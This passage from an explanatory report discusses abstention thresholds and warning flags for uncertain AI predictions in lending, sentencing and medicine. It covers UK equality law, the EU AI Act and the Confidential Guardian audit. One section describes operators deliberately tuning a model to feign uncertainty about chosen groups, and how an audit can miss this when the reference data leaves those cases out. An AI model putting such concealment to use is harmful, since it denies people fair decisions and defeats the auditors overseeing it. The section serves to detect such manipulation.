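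Indirect discrimination is the more plausible claim. It concerns a rule that applies to everyone but puts one group at a disadvantage. Suppose a lender's system withholds every prediction with an entropy above about 0.72 bits, which means any probability of repayment between 20% and 80%. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The lender applies the same rule to all applicants. The rule does not mention race or sex, but the Act covers neutral rules too.
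2. The rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Applicants from groups with short or incomplete credit histories get more uncertain predictions. Their applications go to manual review more often, take longer, and depend more on which loan officer reads them. They also lose whatever information the prediction contained.
3. The lender can defend the rule as a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim, such as fewer wrong refusals. It must show that the rule serves this aim and is reasonably necessary, given the less discriminatory alternatives.

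The lender's defence is weakest at the last step. Withholding predictions serves the aim only if loan officers make fewer mistakes without them. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that they do, citing research by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang in which most human overrides of a model were either no better than random or favoured groups that already had an advantage. Sargeant and colleagues also name three alternatives to withholding predictions: recalibrating the model, setting a separate threshold for each group, and showing the prediction with a warning.

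Recalibration is the obvious remedy when the model underestimates a group's probability of repayment. If it predicts 75% for applicants who actually repay 85% of the time, the entropy is 0.81 bits and their applications go to review. With the correct probability, the entropy would be 0.61 bits and the applications would not go to review. Sargeant and colleagues argue that such an error strengthens the claim, because the lender could have corrected it.

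But recalibration can also increase the disadvantage. In the earlier example with three groups, correcting the model's overconfidence about group B and using a matching threshold cut that group's coverage from 38% to 7%. Separate thresholds also carry a legal risk, since a lender that sets them by race treats applicants differently because of race. A warning avoids that problem, which partly explains why so much of the argument depends on it.

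### The credit and reoffending cases

For the design with a warning (the yellow flag), Sargeant and colleagues go through the four possible combinations of an uncertain prediction and a human decision.

| Model's uncertain prediction | Human's decision | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | Agrees: loan refused or strict sentence | The human disregards the flag and passes on the model's bias |
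| Low risk | Overrides: loan refused or strict sentence | The human acts on prejudice or on a dislike of uncertain predictions |
| Low risk | Agrees: loan granted or light sentence | The human may not have thought about it, and the borrower may default |
| High risk | Overrides: loan granted or light sentence | This could help people with sparse records, but there is little evidence that it does |

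The second combination worries Sargeant and colleagues most, because the applicant would have got the loan if the lender had followed the model. Suppose loan officers see 100 flagged "low risk" predictions from each of two groups and refuse 10 applicants from one group and 25 from the other. The flag applies to both groups in the same way, but it has given the officers an opportunity to treat the groups differently. Sargeant and colleagues accept that a warning with this effect could itself fail the proportionality test. The lender would then have to consider better explanations, training, or a duty to record the reasons for each override.

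In the reoffending case, by contrast, judges normally decide without a model, so the court has to justify using a prediction at all. The consequences are also more serious than those of a refused loan. Sargeant and colleagues' British example is a tool that West Yorkshire Police use to grade people's likelihood of reoffending as low, medium or high. The force treats the grade as support for a decision, and its policy acknowledges that gender-based violence contributes to women's offending more often than to men's. A model whose data leave out coercion may therefore misjudge women's risk.

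Public bodies also have a duty to consider equality before anyone proves discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body that buys a model without asking the supplier about within-group calibration is unlikely to meet the duty. Private lenders have no equivalent duty to investigate.

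### Withholding a prediction or showing it with a warning

Sargeant and colleagues prefer the warning because it keeps everyone in the same process. Abstention means that some people are assessed without the model's help, and this happens to some groups more often than others. It also discards the prediction, which may still be informative when it is close to the threshold. A warning is therefore the less restrictive measure, and a lender that withholds predictions has to explain why a warning would not have been enough.

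The best reply is that a wrong prediction can mislead the person who sees it. In the experiments described earlier, people generally made better decisions when the system hid an unreliable prediction than when it showed one. A lender could use such evidence in court. If warnings lead to more wrong refusals than withholding predictions does, they do not achieve the aim equally well, and withholding may be necessary.

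An American case gives some reason to take this reply seriously. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing if the score was not the sole basis for the decision. It also required five written warnings with each report, including one that some studies had raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately classifies minority offenders as high risk. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical. Judges have little means of evaluating the tool, and their judgement tends to shift towards a score they have seen.

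Sargeant and colleagues leave open whether warnings improve decisions, and call for studies of whether people override flagged predictions more often for some groups. Their preference for warnings therefore rests on legal grounds and could change with the evidence. A lender could collect some of that evidence by randomly withholding half of its uncertain predictions, flagging the other half, and comparing the decisions in the two halves.

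Data protection law complicates the choice between flagging and abstaining. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows organizations to make fully automated decisions, with tighter limits for especially sensitive data. They must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, so lenders have an incentive to add a reviewer, even one who approves whatever the model recommends. A flag may look like meaningful involvement even if the reviewer ignores it. Abstention has a similar weakness, because staff may approve all the confident predictions that the system still shows them without checking them.

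### What the EU AI Act requires for each group

The EU's AI Act regulates the system itself, whereas the Equality Act applies to how an organization treats people. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on providers, the companies that develop them. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to examine their data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against those biases.

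The European Commission's *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, but not equal performance across groups. It also covers deliberate interference, including altered training data and adversarial examples. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions.

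Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable human overseers to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of this attempt to remove bias from human oversight.

Two further provisions, both on the European Commission's site, concern reporting. *Article 13* covers the instructions that providers give to deployers, the organizations that use the system, and Annex IV covers the technical documentation.

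| Provision | What it requires | Anything by group? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 10 | Representative data and checks for bias | Data must suit the groups on whom the system will be used, where applicable |
| Article 13 | Instructions that state accuracy and robustness | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" |
| Annex IV | Documentation of capabilities and limits | Accuracy for specific groups |
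| Article 14 | Effective human oversight | No |
| Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy and robustness | No |

The Act therefore requires providers to look for differences between groups and to document some of them, but these provisions neither limit the size of the differences nor mention abstention rates. For the hospital's skin-lesion classifier, a provider might report 95% accuracy for lighter skin and 80% for darker skin on the cases the model decides. These figures would not show that the model abstains on 12.5% of lighter-skin cases and 40% of darker-skin cases.

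Checking a model for bias between groups often requires sensitive data, such as patients' ethnicity. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 also allows hospitals, lenders and authorities that deploy high-risk systems to use such data for these checks. They may use it only in exceptional cases, when strictly necessary and with strict safeguards.

The high-risk duties start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for products, but systems already on the market by then may be exempt. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the duties, unless it significantly changes the design. It is unclear whether a new abstention threshold would count as such a change. According to Legal 500, a separate rule applies to systems intended for public authorities.

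### An audit for deliberate misuse

An operator could also make a model look uncertain about chosen people in order to refuse them. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit to detect this by testing the model's calibration. If a model is 60% confident about a set of cases but right about 94% of them, it is reporting far too much uncertainty. An accuracy test would not be enough, because a model can report low confidence and still choose the right label.

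The operator may not want to reveal its model, so the audit uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. It works as follows:

1. The auditor supplies a reference dataset of cases with known outcomes.
2. The operator commits to its model cryptographically, which prevents it from substituting a different one during the audit.
3. The operator runs the model on every reference case and proves that it did so correctly.
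4. The protocol sorts the cases into bins by confidence, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions.
5. The auditor learns whether the difference in every bin is below a tolerance set in advance, but nothing about the model's parameters.

The same kind of proof can show that the confidence score behind a real decision came from the committed model. Without it, an operator could pass the audit with one model and use another on its customers.

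A common summary of the differences is the expected calibration error,

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of cases in bin m and N the total. This average can hide a serious problem in a small group. If the model is 34 percentage points underconfident about 2% of cases, they add only 0.7 points to the average. That is why the audit checks each bin separately.

To test the audit, Rabanser and colleagues trained models to be artificially uncertain about one group of cases. The last column of the table shows the calibration error at the confidence level they had set for that group.

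| Data | Share of cases in the group | Overall accuracy: before / after | Average calibration error: before / after | Error in the affected bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 1.0% | 84.0% / 83.9% | 6.6 / 18.2 points | 58 points |
| UTKFace, age from face | 22.9% | 56.9% / 57.0% | 6.7 / 17.3 points | 33 points |
| Credit, loan repayment | 2.2% | 91.7% / 91.8% | 0.9 / 2.9 points | 11 points |
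| Adult Income | 8.4% | 85.0% / 84.9% | 1.1 / 2.3 points | 9 points |

Accuracy hardly changed, but the calibration error rose every time. The averages probably overstate how easy detection is. On CIFAR-100, changing the model's confidence on 1% of the images could raise the average by at most about 1 point, yet it rose by 11.6. Either the model's confidence also changed on many other images, or the calibration test contained a larger share of affected images.

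The table also shows why one tolerance can't suit every model. The altered credit model had an average error of 2.9 points, less than half that of the unaltered face model. An auditor who allowed 5 points for every model would pass the altered model and fail the unaltered one.

The time and data transfer an audit requires depend heavily on the model. At the published speeds, an audit with 1,000 reference cases would take 7 minutes for the credit model and 12 minutes for the income model. For the face model, it would take almost four days, and the two sides would have to exchange more than a terabyte of data. The figures for image models are estimates, but auditing a hospital's imaging system would clearly require much more computing power or a smaller reference dataset.

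### What the reference data can miss

The audit can find a problem only among the kinds of people in the reference dataset. As Rabanser and colleagues removed more of the affected cases from the reference data, detection became less reliable on every dataset. Suppose the model states 60% confidence for every case in one bin, which contains 80 ordinary cases that it gets right 60% of the time and 20 affected cases that it gets right 94% of the time. Accuracy in the bin is 66.8%, so the error is 6.8 points. With only 5 affected cases, the error falls to 2 points, which an auditor could easily attribute to chance.

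Checking each group separately would prevent this dilution, since the error among the affected cases alone is 34 points. But the auditor would have to know which groups to check. In the credit test, the affected group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements. A check by age alone could miss them. An operator that supplied its own reference data could also leave them out, so Rabanser and colleagues recommend this less demanding arrangement only where the auditor can trust the operator.

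A failed audit does not prove intent, because models often become miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues treat such a failure as a reason to investigate further. This limitation matters less for a claim of indirect discrimination, because the claimant does not have to prove intent and a correctable error already weakens the lender's defence.

A model can pass the audit and still abstain unfairly. Even a well-calibrated model can hand over far more cases from one group, and the audit does not cover what happens to those cases afterwards.

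### What a regulator would need to record

A regulator would therefore need records of the whole process, including the human's part. Sargeant and colleagues recommend logging each prediction's entropy, whether the system withheld or flagged it, and whether and why the human agreed. From these logs, plus dates and later outcomes, a regulator could calculate the abstention rate, waiting time and final error rate for each group. The table shows invented figures for a lender. An error is the refusal of an applicant who would have repaid. For simplicity, applicants who would have repaid have the same abstention rate as everyone else in their group.

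| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 15% | 35% |
| Average wait if the model decides | 1 day | 1 day |
| Average wait if a loan officer decides | 8 days | 12 days |
| Average wait, all applicants | 2.1 days | 4.9 days |
| Wrong refusals by the model | 4% | 5% |
| Wrong refusals by loan officers | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong refusals, all decisions | 4.9% | 10.3% |

An audit of the model's own decisions would find a gap in error rates of 1 point, while the gap in final decisions is more than 5 points. If the model abstained on only 15% of group B, that group's final error rate would be 7.3%, so group B's higher abstention rate accounts for about 3 points of the gap. Most of the rest comes from the loan officers, and a better threshold would not remove it.

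Waiting times should include applicants who give up. Someone who withdraws after three weeks has not been refused and would not be counted among the errors, even though they may have lost the loan because of the delay.

The final error rate is the hardest to obtain. A lender can see which borrowers default, but it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It could estimate how many would have by granting a small random sample of the loans it would otherwise refuse, with enough applicants from each group to compare the groups. A hospital could biopsy or follow up a sample of the lesions it believes are benign. Courts can't give light sentences at random to see who reoffends, so for sentencing a regulator would know the abstention rates and delays much more precisely than the error rates.
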